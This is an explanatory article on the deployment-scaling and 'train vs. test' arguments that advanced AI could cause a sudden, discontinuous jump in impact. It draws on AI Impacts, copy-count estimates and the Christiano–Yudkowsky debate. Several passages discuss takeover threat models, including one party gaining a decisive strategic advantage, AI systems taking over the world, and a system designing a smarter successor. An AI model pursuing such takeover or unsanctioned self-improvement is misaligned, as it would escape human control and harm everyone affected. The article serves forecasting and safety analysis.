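# The deployment-scaling argument for discontinuous AI impact

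## What does the argument say, and where does it come from?

The deployment-scaling argument is that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change the world suddenly, because the number of AI systems of a new kind could go from zero to very large in a short time. Developing the first such system may take years of research and an enormous amount of computing, but once it exists, its developers can run very many copies almost at once.

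### Training, inference and copies

Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing their abilities by hand. A computer runs examples through a large mathematical function and repeatedly adjusts the function's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, Brundage describes how this works for language models, which he saw first-hand while working at OpenAI. The network tries to complete billions of sentences, and software adjusts the parameters after each mistake. The network learns grammar, knowledge about the world and some rudimentary reasoning this way. Training produces a fixed set of parameters, and the developer pays for it once, however many people use the system.

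Using the finished model is called inference. A user types a question, and the hardware runs it through the parameters to produce an answer. One answer takes very little computation compared with the training run, but each question requires its own computation. Researchers also call this stage "test time", because they test a trained model on material that was not in its training data. One version of the argument is therefore called "train vs. test", where "test" means running the model.

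In this debate, a copy is one running instance of a trained model, working on its own task. Duplicating the parameters is nearly free, as with any software, but running each copy takes chips and electricity. Even so, AI differs sharply from human labour, because a hospital must train each surgeon from the beginning, while a developer that has trained one model has in effect trained all of its copies. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on how fast AI might transform the world, makes the same comparison with office workers: starting up millions of instances costs far less than training millions of employees.

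The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, similarly describes AGI as AI that performs a broad range of intellectual tasks just as people can. Generality matters because it would let copies of the system do many kinds of work, whereas copies of a chess program can only play chess. A million copies of an AGI would be more like a million extra engineers, lawyers and scientists, and some of them could work on better AI.

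### AI Impacts' collection of arguments

The argument appears in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a web page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course and consequences of AI. The group published the page on 23 February 2018 and last updated it on 26 May 2020. The page is part of AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which collected cases of sudden progress in other technologies to learn whether AI was likely to progress suddenly too.

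The researcher Katja Grace explained the motive in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), published a day after the page appeared. Grace began with the question of whether advanced AI would let a small group of people or AI systems take over the world. People worried about AI had gathered many arguments on this over the years, but few had changed anyone's mind. Grace wanted the evidence written down, since much of it seemed to be in personal conversations.

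AI Impacts named no proponent for either version of the argument and quoted nobody, so the published argument is a reconstruction by people who did not believe its conclusion. Grace found none of the collected arguments very compelling, yet many people who had thought about the matter gave a substantial probability to a "local takeoff", in which a single project races ahead of everyone else. She concluded that she was probably missing something and invited readers to send in better versions.

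On the page, AI Impacts first considered how likely a sudden jump is in any technology, knowing nothing special about it, and concluded that the chance is quite low. It then listed eleven arguments that AGI might be different and replied to each. Some start from the evolution of the human brain, and others from the possibility that intelligence is one simple algorithm or that AI will improve itself in a feedback loop. "Deployment scaling" and "train vs. test" are two of the eleven. AI Impacts found none of the arguments convincing, but it called the question open and noted that many thinkers disagreed with its view.

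A sudden jump on the way to AGI would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that nobody else could stop that party from getting its way. It would also make it more likely that everything depends on a single deployment, when somebody first switches the crucial system on, and make other very sudden surprises more likely. AI Impacts thought that the first two arguably require a large jump. If so, how much effort people should put into planning for them depends on how likely the jump is.

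Kokotajlo (2019) disputed that link in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, a post on AI Impacts' own blog. He was responding to an argument he had heard several times, that jumps are rare, so AI progress will resemble the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread over many projects and coalitions forming against whoever leads. Grace herself had allowed that a takeover could happen without a step change in anything, though she thought it less likely. Refuting the deployment-scaling argument would therefore lower the odds of a sudden takeover without ruling one out.

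### How to measure a discontinuity

AI Impacts replaces the vague word "sudden" with "discontinuity", which it defines as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from past progress. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress the advance equals.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a worked example. Suppose a technology scored 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and 5 years have actually passed, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. In general:

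size in years = (progress since the last measurement ÷ past progress per year) − years elapsed

AI Impacts called a discontinuity of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large." Because the group subtracts the elapsed time, it does not count a discontinuity when a field stands still for a century and then returns to its trend by making all the expected progress at once.

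Many technologies improve by a steady percentage rather than a steady amount. For these, the calculation follows the exponential curve, which makes a discontinuity harder to achieve. If a measure already doubles every year, a sudden tenfold gain is worth only a little over three years of progress, and reaching the ten-year threshold takes a gain of about a thousandfold. A large number of new copies therefore does not establish a discontinuity unless we also know how fast the relevant measure was rising before they arrived.

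AI Impacts illustrated its definition with computer chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another, and AI Impacts initially found a jump in these ratings in 2007 worth a bit over five years of earlier progress. Its later *Historic trends in chess AI* dates the jump to 2008 and puts it at four years. Part of that jump seems to have come from the testing equipment. The association moved some programs to a faster computer with eight times the memory at about the time a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Both estimates are well short of ten years. The revision also shows how much the result depends on judgment about the data and the trend, as AI Impacts acknowledged.

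The choice of measure also matters. The first unit of anything raises its count from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress under the formula. AI Impacts gave the example of Xootr scooters, whose number presumably jumped this way on the first day of production, though nobody would call that a turning point in transport. The group excluded such cases and looked for jumps in measures that already had a history and that people cared about.

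A discontinuity in this sense is also different from rapid change, because progress can be very fast and still follow a curve that someone could have predicted. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, a later essay that lists the AI Impacts page among its starting points, distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from one that is fast but continuous. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from useful to transformative.

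### Deployment scaling

The broader version of the argument rests on how little effort it takes to make more copies after the first. Set out step by step, it runs:

1. Developing the first AGI system takes a great deal of research effort.
2. Once that system exists, making a large number of them takes very little more.
3. So a huge number of AGI systems could exist shortly after the first one.
4. **The disputed step:** the arrival of that many AGI systems would be a discontinuity in something like global intelligence.
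5. So the development of the first AGI would bring a discontinuity.

AI Impacts accepted the opening premises, which it thought true of almost every product and especially of software. It objected to the step from "many copies" to "discontinuity", arguing that the copies would replace slightly worse systems already running in large numbers.

Step 3 also depends on an unstated assumption that enough hardware would be available. Copying a system takes little effort, but running a huge number of copies requires a huge amount of hardware, and the entry on deployment scaling does not specify where that hardware would come from.

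AI Impacts offered two candidates for what would jump, "something like global intelligence" and global intelligence outside human brains. The choice greatly affects the size of the jump. Suppose, with invented figures, that human brains contribute 100 units of intelligence to the world, machines contribute 1, and the new copies add 10. The world total rises by about a tenth, from 101 to 111, while intelligence outside brains grows elevenfold, from 1 to 11. Neither quantity has an agreed unit or a historical record. AI Impacts' method requires at least two earlier data points to check for a break in a trend, so by that standard nobody could yet calculate how large this discontinuity would be.

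### Train vs. test

The more specific version fills the gap about hardware. It starts from a ranking of what developers use computation for:

1. Developing AGI takes computation for three purposes: searching through possible software designs, training particular systems, and running a trained system.
2. The search takes much more computation than training does, and training takes much more than running.
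3. So by the time the search succeeds, hardware must be plentiful enough to do a huge amount of training quickly.
4. Once the training is done, that hardware can run vast numbers of the resulting systems.
5. **The disputed step:** the sudden appearance of so many well-trained AGI systems would be a discontinuity.

Here developers don't have to build new data centres after the breakthrough, because they already have the machines they used to reach it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the search for a design used as much computation as a thousand training runs. Developers who spent a year on that search could afterwards complete nearly three training runs a day on the same machines. Because running a system takes less computation than training it, the number of working systems then multiplies again. AI Impacts said it tended to think the ranking was right, but gave no figures for it.

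People often merge the two versions, but they can fail separately. If running a single AGI took as much hardware as training it, the "train vs. test" claim that training takes more would be false, and only a handful of copies could start work at first. The basic premise of deployment scaling would still hold, because making another copy would take almost no research, though it would have to wait for more chips.

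They also predict jumps in different things. For "train vs. test" it is the number of well-trained instances of AGI systems, which is easier to count than global intelligence but much less informative. Like the number of Xootr scooters, that number starts at zero, so it will jump as soon as the first systems run. AI Impacts gives the example of an update to Apple's OSX operating system. On release day, the number of people using that version presumably jumps, while the number using any operating system does not. The conclusion matters only if the new copies noticeably affect some broader measure, such as the amount or quality of intellectual work done, and the premises about computation do not establish whether they would.

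AI Impacts judged that the deployment-scaling argument rests on a confusion and fails unless some other large discontinuity is already present. It judged the "train vs. test" argument similarly weak, but thought it was more likely to have missed a stronger version of that argument that others find compelling.

### Christiano's argument of the same name

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was compiling his own list at the same time and published it as *Takeoff speeds* on 24 February 2018. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the essay revisited Robin Hanson's older arguments for gradual change and added new ones. It too has a section headed "Train vs. test". Three years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a far more abrupt takeoff, went through the essay heading by heading. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) reproduce the exchange.

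AI Impacts and Christiano discuss different quantities under the same heading. AI Impacts' version is about how much more computation it takes to train a system than to run it, and therefore how many systems can start work at once. Christiano replies, in brief, that somebody will already have trained a slightly worse AI. His reply is about how much better a newly trained system is than the one before it. These quantities can vary independently, since a developer could have enough computation to run a million copies of a model that barely improves on last year's, or only a few copies of one that far surpasses it.

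## How many copies could run once training ends?

According to the "train vs. test" argument, the machines that produced the first AGI could afterwards run vast numbers of copies of it. AI Impacts never estimated how many. Several people have since made estimates for language models, ranging from hundreds of thousands of copies to hundreds of millions. The calculation is short, and most of the variation comes from assumptions about training data, memory and how much work each task takes.

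### Deriving the number

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Finnveden, in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023), worked out how many tokens a second a training cluster could produce if its owner switched it entirely to inference. He used four quantities:

- p, the number of parameters in the model
- m, the number of training tokens per parameter
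- k, the operations per parameter needed to run one token through the model
- N, the length of training in seconds

Running one token through the finished model takes kp operations. The model trains on mp tokens, and each of these costs about three times as much as a token in ordinary use. The computer first runs the token through the network to get a prediction, which takes kp operations. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many again. So:

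total training computation = 3kp × mp = 3kmp²

A cluster that does this in N seconds performs 3kmp²/N operations a second. Dividing by the cost of one token gives its output when it runs the model instead:

tokens per second = (3kmp²/N) ÷ kp = 3mp/N

The k cancels because extra operations per parameter increase the compute needed for training and running in the same proportion. One p cancels for the same reason. That leaves mp, the number of training tokens, so a cluster can run the model on new tokens three times as fast as it processed the training data. A bigger model therefore yields more copies only if its developer also trains it on more data, which developers generally do. Finnveden used a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, from DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model.

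Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The cluster processes 3.9 million tokens a second during training and could produce about 11.6 million a second afterwards. If each copy runs at 50 tokens a second, several times faster than a person reads, the cluster could run about 230,000 copies. Halving the training time would take a cluster twice as large, which could run twice as many copies. Developers can't extend training indefinitely. Finnveden cited an estimate that large runs will last less than 14 or 15 months, because a rival who starts later can use better chips and algorithms.

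Finnveden also applied the formula to the largest model the world could have trained at the time. He estimated that the world's AI chips could perform 4 × 10²¹ operations a second in total and assumed that a quarter of them would spend a year on one training run. He set k at 4, which allows for chips running at half their rated speed. That is enough compute to train a model of about 11 trillion parameters. The same chips could then produce about 23 million tokens a second, enough for about 500,000 streams of 50 tokens a second. The post's last line gives the model 16 trillion parameters, apparently by mistake, since the result follows from 11 trillion.

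He offered this as a rough minimum. If human-level AI needed a smaller model, its training cluster would be smaller too, but each copy would need less compute to run, so a quarter of the world's chips could run more copies. If it needed a larger model, the developer would have to wait for more hardware, which would also raise the number of copies. But he added that a quarter was probably too generous, since many of the world's chips lacked the memory to run such a model efficiently.

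### Other estimates

The largest and oldest estimate comes from Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He concluded that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He assumed that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of running time. He based these numbers on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates AI's computing needs by comparison with the brain, and adjusted them for AI that arrives around 2036.

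The computation used to train the illustrative model above would run it for about 57,000 years, less than a five-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. The gap reflects how much experience each system needs in training. Using the same factor of three, Karnofsky's system would go through about 100 million years of experience, while a single copy of the illustrative model, reading 50 tokens a second, would get through its 30 trillion training tokens in about 19,000 years. His estimate therefore depends on human-level AI needing far more training computation, relative to the computation needed to run it, than the illustrative model does.

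A reader objected to Karnofsky that a developer who had spent 99% of its budget on training could afford to run very few copies, especially on rented machines. Karnofsky conceded that the first such model might use up everything its developer had. But he thought that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay at least as much again once it had worked, and that cheaper computing would soon make the total affordable for someone. Long rental contracts also weaken the objection, because the developer still has the chips when a training run ends. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power this way, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI.

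A pseudonymous writer started from real hardware instead. devrandom, in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), used Meta's Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. "Compute overhang" here means that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the first. Meta had trained the model on a cluster of about 24,000 chips. One Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the time, could generate about 2,000 tokens a second with it, enough for 50 copies at 40 tokens a second each:

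(2,000 ÷ 40) × 24,000 = 1.2 million copies

This agrees with Finnveden's formula if the cluster could process Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens in about eleven days. The count is higher than 230,000 mainly because the cluster is large relative to the amount of training. devrandom then assumed that the same ratio would hold for an AGI, which is much less certain than the arithmetic.

The best-known figure comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run "millions of instances of it", each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He gave no calculation, and the figure was a projection that matched the clusters he expected by about 2027. He repeated it almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). In the illustrative 90-day run, every million copies at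 50 tokens a second would require about 130 trillion training tokens, so running millions would take either much more data or a cluster that finishes training much faster.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be running about a million copies of its AI at 50 times human thinking speed. This would use only 6% of the company's computing power, but the forecast assumes large gains in algorithmic efficiency before then.

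### Memory and the cost of generating text

In practice, generating a token takes more chip time than reading one, a difference that Finnveden's formula leaves out. During training the whole text is available, so the chips can process many tokens at once. A running model must finish each token before it starts the next, and each time the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory. Operators therefore run many copies on the same chips, so that one fetch serves all of them.

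The copies can share parameters, but each needs its own working memory of the task so far, called the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. One commenter under devrandom's post argued that memory would run out well before processing power. If an AGI had 100 trillion parameters, roughly the scale of a brain, and each copy's working memory took up 1% as much space as the parameters, a million copies would need on the order of 10 million chips, about 400 times as many as in Meta's cluster.

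Another commenter thought the penalty was much smaller. AI companies charged only about three to five times as much for generated tokens as for tokens read, which suggested that generation was perhaps 3 to 10 times less efficient. In the illustrative cluster, that would cut 230,000 copies to between 23,000 and 77,000. The first commenter replied that prices reflect what customers currently ask for, and that many requests are short questions needing little working memory, while a copy doing a skilled job has to hold weeks of context in memory.

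Later figures support the point about long tasks. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens Nvidia's newest chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could have generated at the end of 2025 with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Epoch AI checked its calculation against 111 real test runs. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could generate 500 million. Longer context alone cut output by a factor of 40, because the chips must process more input before each answer and fetch more stored context for every token they generate.

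Better engineering recovers some of the loss. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Epoch AI credited this method with raising total output by 1.6 to 2 times. Operators can also run fewer copies at higher speed. A later reviewer of Finnveden's post noted that leading models commonly ran at 100 tokens a second, and that specialised chips could reach about 1,000, probably at a much higher cost per token.

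### More computation for each task

You can't tell how much work running copies can do just by counting them, because a copy may need more tokens than a person would to finish the same job. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) tried to convert tokens into workers in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* They estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day, equal to 4.4 million continuous streams of 50 tokens a second.

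People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On that basis, OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Denain and colleagues combined the methods into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Their estimate covers only tasks that the model could already do.

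Developers also deliberately increase the number of tokens per task. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that does better on hard problems when it reasons for longer before answering. Using more computation on each task to get better results is called inference scaling. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord explained how it affects the number of copies that could run. He revised the argument in October 2025.

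Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, compared two equally capable systems, one trained more heavily and the other using 100 times as much inference on each task. On the same chips, the developer can run the second system on only 1% as many tasks. In the illustrative case, 230,000 copies would do the work of about 2,300. Ord noted that one could equally imagine the full number of copies, each working 100 times more slowly, since the daily output is the same. He started from Amodei's "millions", which he treated as a description of current models, although Amodei was projecting to about 2027. The factor of 100 doesn't depend on the starting number.

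Using more computation for training, by contrast, increases the number of copies that could run. If a developer uses 100 times as much over the same period, with a constant ratio of data to parameters, the model becomes ten times larger and trains on ten times as much data. Each token then takes ten times as much computation, but the cluster is 100 times as powerful, so it can run ten times as many copies. The early copy-count estimates were based on the assumption that capability would come from this kind of growth.

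Ord also argued that the first human-level systems might cost more to run than people do. If they were much cheaper than human labour, their owner could deploy them at a large profit, spend the profit on more chips and run more copies. Each tenfold increase in inference could raise the cost of using a system up to tenfold, and enough such increases would prevent this cycle for a while. Researchers could then study the systems, and political leaders could see them demonstrated, before the systems transformed the economy.

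The evidence on price was mixed even in 2025. Denain and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's debugging for $1 to $10, while the engineer might cost $50 to $100. But that comparison covers work the model had already mastered, whereas Ord was concerned with work that systems can only just do. Users can also adjust inference to the job, perhaps using 1,000 times the usual amount on a hard mathematical problem and nothing extra on a routine email. The reduction to 1% would then apply only to the tasks that need the extra inference.

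Ord's conclusion changes if the developer uses the extra inference during training. A model can reason at length about many problems, and its developer can train the next model on the best answers. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself, worked this way. At each move, the program ran its network thousands of times to search possible continuations. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search directly, and repeated the process with the improved network.

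The developer runs this extra inference only during training, so the finished model can still need little computation to run. If generating the training material takes nine times as much computation as learning from it, finishing in the same period takes a cluster ten times as large, which can then run ten times as many copies. Ord considered the overall effects of this case ambiguous, but thought it could shorten the time to AGI. He cited reports that xAI used roughly as much computation on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, as on the initial training of Grok 4. Some of the growth in inference has thus already gone into training.

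### Where the chips are when training ends

The ranking behind "train vs. test" puts the search for a design first, training second and running last. Developers' spending provides a check on this ranking. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies. The runs that produced released models accounted for 9.6% of research and development computing costs at OpenAI in 2024. Over twelve-month periods in 2024 and 2025, the share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. Most of the remainder went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

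AI Impacts was therefore right that the search costs more than the training, but at these companies it costs only about three to nine times as much. These figures measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the gap in computing operations is probably smaller.

Training a model takes more computing power than running one copy of it, but running all the copies together can take more than training. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024 and around $500 million on final training runs, according to Epoch AI. In 2025 it divided its computing power about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic put most of its 2025 computing budget into research and training.

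A developer in OpenAI's position could thus run a new system on the cluster that trained it and on two other large groups of chips, those running experiments and those serving customers. If final runs still took a tenth of research spending in 2025, they used about 5% of OpenAI's computing power over the year, while serving customers used about half. These are yearly averages, and a final run may occupy a much larger share for a few weeks. Even so, counting only the training cluster underestimates how many copies a company could run if it is willing to move its other chips to the new model. The underestimate has probably grown, since Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* found that the supply of chips had been growing faster than the size of training runs.

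The number of copies that could run also keeps rising after release. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a constant budget would pay for about 24% more copies at that level each month. Epoch AI's figures also show the world's capacity to run a fixed model growing about 3.4-fold a year, although demand appears to be growing faster.

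Nobody knows whether the cost of running the first AGI would fall as quickly as the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has. If it did, a developer that could get the work of only 2,300 copies at launch could get the work of about 30,000 a year later and 390,000 after two years, without buying more computing power. With heavy inference scaling, the increase that the train-versus-test argument places at the moment training ends would then be spread over two years.

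## Can cheap copying create a jump, or only enlarge one?

Having enough hardware to run a million copies of an AGI does not by itself cause a discontinuity, and AI Impacts denied that the number of copies could.

### The audio-player objection

AI Impacts reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Almost every product, and software above all, is much cheaper to reproduce than to develop.
2. If cheap reproduction caused discontinuities, they would turn up everywhere.
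3. Large discontinuities are rare.
4. The likely reason is that a slightly worse product, the predecessor, is usually already in wide use. Each new copy adds only the difference between the two.

AI Impacts gives the example of a better audio player, which can spread to many machines. But those machines already had an audio player, so each owner gets only a slight improvement. AI Impacts thought the "train vs. test" argument failed for the same reason, because the chips that run the new AGI would otherwise run software nearly as good.

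AI Impacts conceded that it would have expected a discontinuity if somebody had written human-level AGI software in 2018. Such software would have been far better than anything computers were then doing, and it might have spread quickly to a lot of hardware. But it would already have been far above trend on other measures before anyone copied it. AI Impacts concluded that copying can "amplify" a jump, but that it is hard to see how copying could introduce one.

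### How rare are large jumps?

The objection depends on discontinuities being rare, and in 2018 AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. By 2020 it had examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to superconductors. Twenty of the trends contained a jump of more than ten years, and 15 contained one of more than a hundred. AI Impacts counted 88 jumps from 63 events. Many of the jumps appeared in noisy or patchy data, so it also judged which were "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Only ten events produced a robust jump of more than a hundred years.

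AI Impacts treats 20 out of 38 as something like an upper bound on the proportion of trends with jumps, because it chose trends that looked likely to contain them. Some of the trends also cover many centuries, and on average only about 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large, robust discontinuities.

The results also differ by the kind of thing measured:

| What the trend measured | Trends | With a jump over 10 years | With a jump over 100 years |
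|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job, such as cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Everything else | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Six trends are not many, but the pattern makes sense. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the SS Great Eastern, an 1858 steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size. Its owners apparently never filled its holds, and it ran at a loss for years. A builder willing to spend enough can push one feature far ahead of its trend, but it's harder to make something that much more useful. "Global intelligence", the quantity in the deployment-scaling argument, is closer to usefulness than to ship size.

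The size of the Great Eastern's jump depends heavily on the expected trend. Warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and extending that curve reduces the jump from 400 years of progress to 11 or 13. If AI progress were already accelerating before AGI arrived, a jump of a given size would likewise represent fewer years of progress.

One of the cases was the printing press. European book production rose enough after its invention to count as a discontinuity, but Grace did not consider the discontinuity robust, because the data points were up to a century apart and nearby centuries had jumps almost as large. The effect on the growth rate was clearer, with the doubling time of book production falling from 104 years to 43. The comparison with AGI is loose, because the press made every book cheaper to copy, whereas the first AGI would be a new thing to copy.

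### When the number of copies cancels out

A small model, offered here as an illustration and not taken from AI Impacts, makes the objection exact. Suppose the impact of an AI system is the number of copies running, n, times the value of each copy's work, q. Write n₀ and q₀ for the predecessor and n₁ and q₁ for the new system. Impact then grows by a factor of:

(n₁ × q₁) ÷ (n₀ × q₀)

If the new system takes over its predecessor's chips and needs the same number per copy, n₁ equals n₀. The number of copies cancels, which leaves q₁ ÷ q₀.

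Suppose a million copies of the predecessor each do work worth $10 an hour, and a million copies of the new system replace them, each doing work worth $12. The number of AGIs goes from zero to a million, but the total value of the work rises only 20%, from $10 million an hour to $12 million. The gain would also be 20% with a thousand copies or a billion. The relevant quantity is value per chip. If each new copy needed twice as many chips, the same hardware would run only half a million copies, the total would fall to $6 million an hour, and the owner would do better to keep the old system.

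On a measure that doubles every year, a 20% gain equals about three months of progress, while a ten-year discontinuity requires a thousandfold gain. Measures that grow slowly require a much smaller gain. If the economy grows at 3% a year, a sudden gain of 34% equals ten years of growth.

### Where the cancellation fails

The new system might run on hardware that was not running the predecessor. For this alone to produce a thousandfold gain, the predecessor must have occupied less than a thousandth of the chips that the new system can use. That was easy to imagine in 2018, when hardly any computers ran anything like a general AI system. By 2025 OpenAI was using about half its computing power to serve customers, so moving all its research chips to a new model would only about double the number of copies. Freeing the training cluster doesn't help much either. A cluster also became free when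 the predecessor finished training, so this kind of surge is already part of the trend.

The cancellation also fails if the predecessor is worth almost nothing, because the ratio becomes enormous when q₀ is close to zero. AI Impacts calls this "starting high". Before the first roller coaster, for example, the most joy anyone had got from a roller coaster was zero, so the first one caused a jump in that measure. AI Impacts replies that if a new ability is important, people will already have been pursuing the same end by other means, so one should look for a jump in a broader measure of success at that end. An AGI that could revolutionise the economy should also cause a jump in the ability to turn resources into profit.

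In the model, this means adding the people who already do the work. Suppose a research field has 100,000 researchers, its output grows by 5% a year, and the previous AI system is useless to the researchers. The owner of a new system then runs 230,000 copies, each doing one researcher's work. Output rises 3.3-fold, equal to about 24 years of progress at the old rate. A single copy would have raised output by 0.001%.

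AI Impacts could call this amplification, because the new system was far better than its predecessor before anybody copied it. If 230,000 copies of the predecessor had each been doing 80% of a researcher's work, the new system would have raised output by only 16%. But the discontinuity in one system's ability became a discontinuity in the whole field's output only because there were so many copies.

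Current systems look more like useful predecessors than useless ones. Denain and colleagues' uncertain estimate was that GPT-5 in 2025 produced as much as about 7 million workers would on the tasks it could do. An AGI would therefore replace a widely used system at many tasks. But q₀ could still be close to zero on tasks that no earlier model could do.

### Would a slightly worse system come first?

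Christiano gives an economic reason to expect a good predecessor in his reply to "train vs. test", which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) reproduce. Suppose a developer can raise enough money to train an AGI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could almost certainly have justified raising half as much to train a system that would only transform the world, and then made absurd profits for six months. If the AGI would bring a decisive military advantage, a rival could have spent less, sooner, to gain a smaller but still large advantage. This competition keeps the gap between q₁ and q₀ small.

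This works only if half the money buys a large share of the value, investors see the opportunity, and the developer is free to exploit it. Christiano's post *arguments about fast takeoff* (2018) makes the general case that a worse version of something is easier to build and that a worse AGI would have almost as large an impact. He thought history supported this pattern very well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

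Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse system would come first. He objected that a system with 95% of the technology may have far less than 95% of the impact, perhaps even less than 10%. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology", but they have far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the planet. He also asked where to find the cryptocurrency that appeared a year before Bitcoin, with all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

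Yudkowsky's clearest example is a nuclear chain reaction. Each neutron that splits an atom releases others, and the multiplication factor is the average number that go on to split another atom. The reaction dies out if this factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. After 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 shrinks the number of neutrons to about a twenty-thousandth of what it was, while a factor of 1.001 multiplies it by about 22,000. A 0.2% increase in the factor therefore makes the final number of neutrons several hundred million times larger. Yudkowsky expects AI to have a similar threshold, where a system becomes good enough at improving itself for the improvements to compound, or general enough to master whole areas of work at once.

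He also doubted that the predecessor would earn its developer a fortune, because regulation and bureaucracy would keep it out of much of the economy. He granted that if technology, cognition and the environment all changed smoothly, somebody should be able to make a lot of money from a more primitive version first.

Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by pointing out that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or build machines. AI developers select for usefulness, so their equivalent of a chimpanzee would be far more useful than a real one. Yudkowsky still thought human evolution showed that a small change in design can produce a very wide range of abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for. On self-improvement, Christiano thought that if one system could transform itself in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and would have done so first.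 He expected big jumps mainly where little money had been spent before, as when DeepMind took over from individual programmers in computer Go, and not in an industry that had already spent trillions.

The chimpanzee case is good evidence that such a jump is possible, but weaker evidence that AI developers will make the jump in one step, because they test and sell intermediate versions, whereas evolution did not select for usefulness. Bitcoin does not fit Christiano's argument well, because the argument is about fields where many rivals are already spending heavily.

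Nuclear weapons, which Grace studied closely, are the best historical case for Yudkowsky. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of the same weight of TNT to twice its power. Early nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. Grace found no clear improvement in the cost of a given amount of explosive power, though the evidence was weak. The chain reaction is also only one possible cause of the jump in power. Others are that physicists had recently discovered a new source of energy, that the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 money on the Manhattan Project, and that people realised such weapons were possible only after a huge effort to build them was already well worth making. Commenters on *observed patterns around major technological advancements* disagree about how much the physics of critical mass explains, since producing enough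 uranium and plutonium was a large part of the work.

In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios for AI, a project puts together the parts of a general intelligence, makes it 100 times larger by adding chips, and has it design a smarter successor. Plentiful hardware greatly enlarges the effect, but only after somebody has found a design that most earlier systems lacked. This fits AI Impacts' view that copying can enlarge a jump but not create one, though Yudkowsky thinks the necessary jump is likely and AI Impacts doesn't.

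### Many weak copies before one good one

Cheap copying may even make a jump less likely, because developers can also copy the weaker models that come first. In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, Finnveden compared the 23 million tokens a second he had calculated for the world's largest possible model with how much thinking human AI researchers do. If one token were worth as much as one second of a researcher's thought, AI would already be doing far more research than people. AI should therefore overtake people in research while each token is still worth much less than that.

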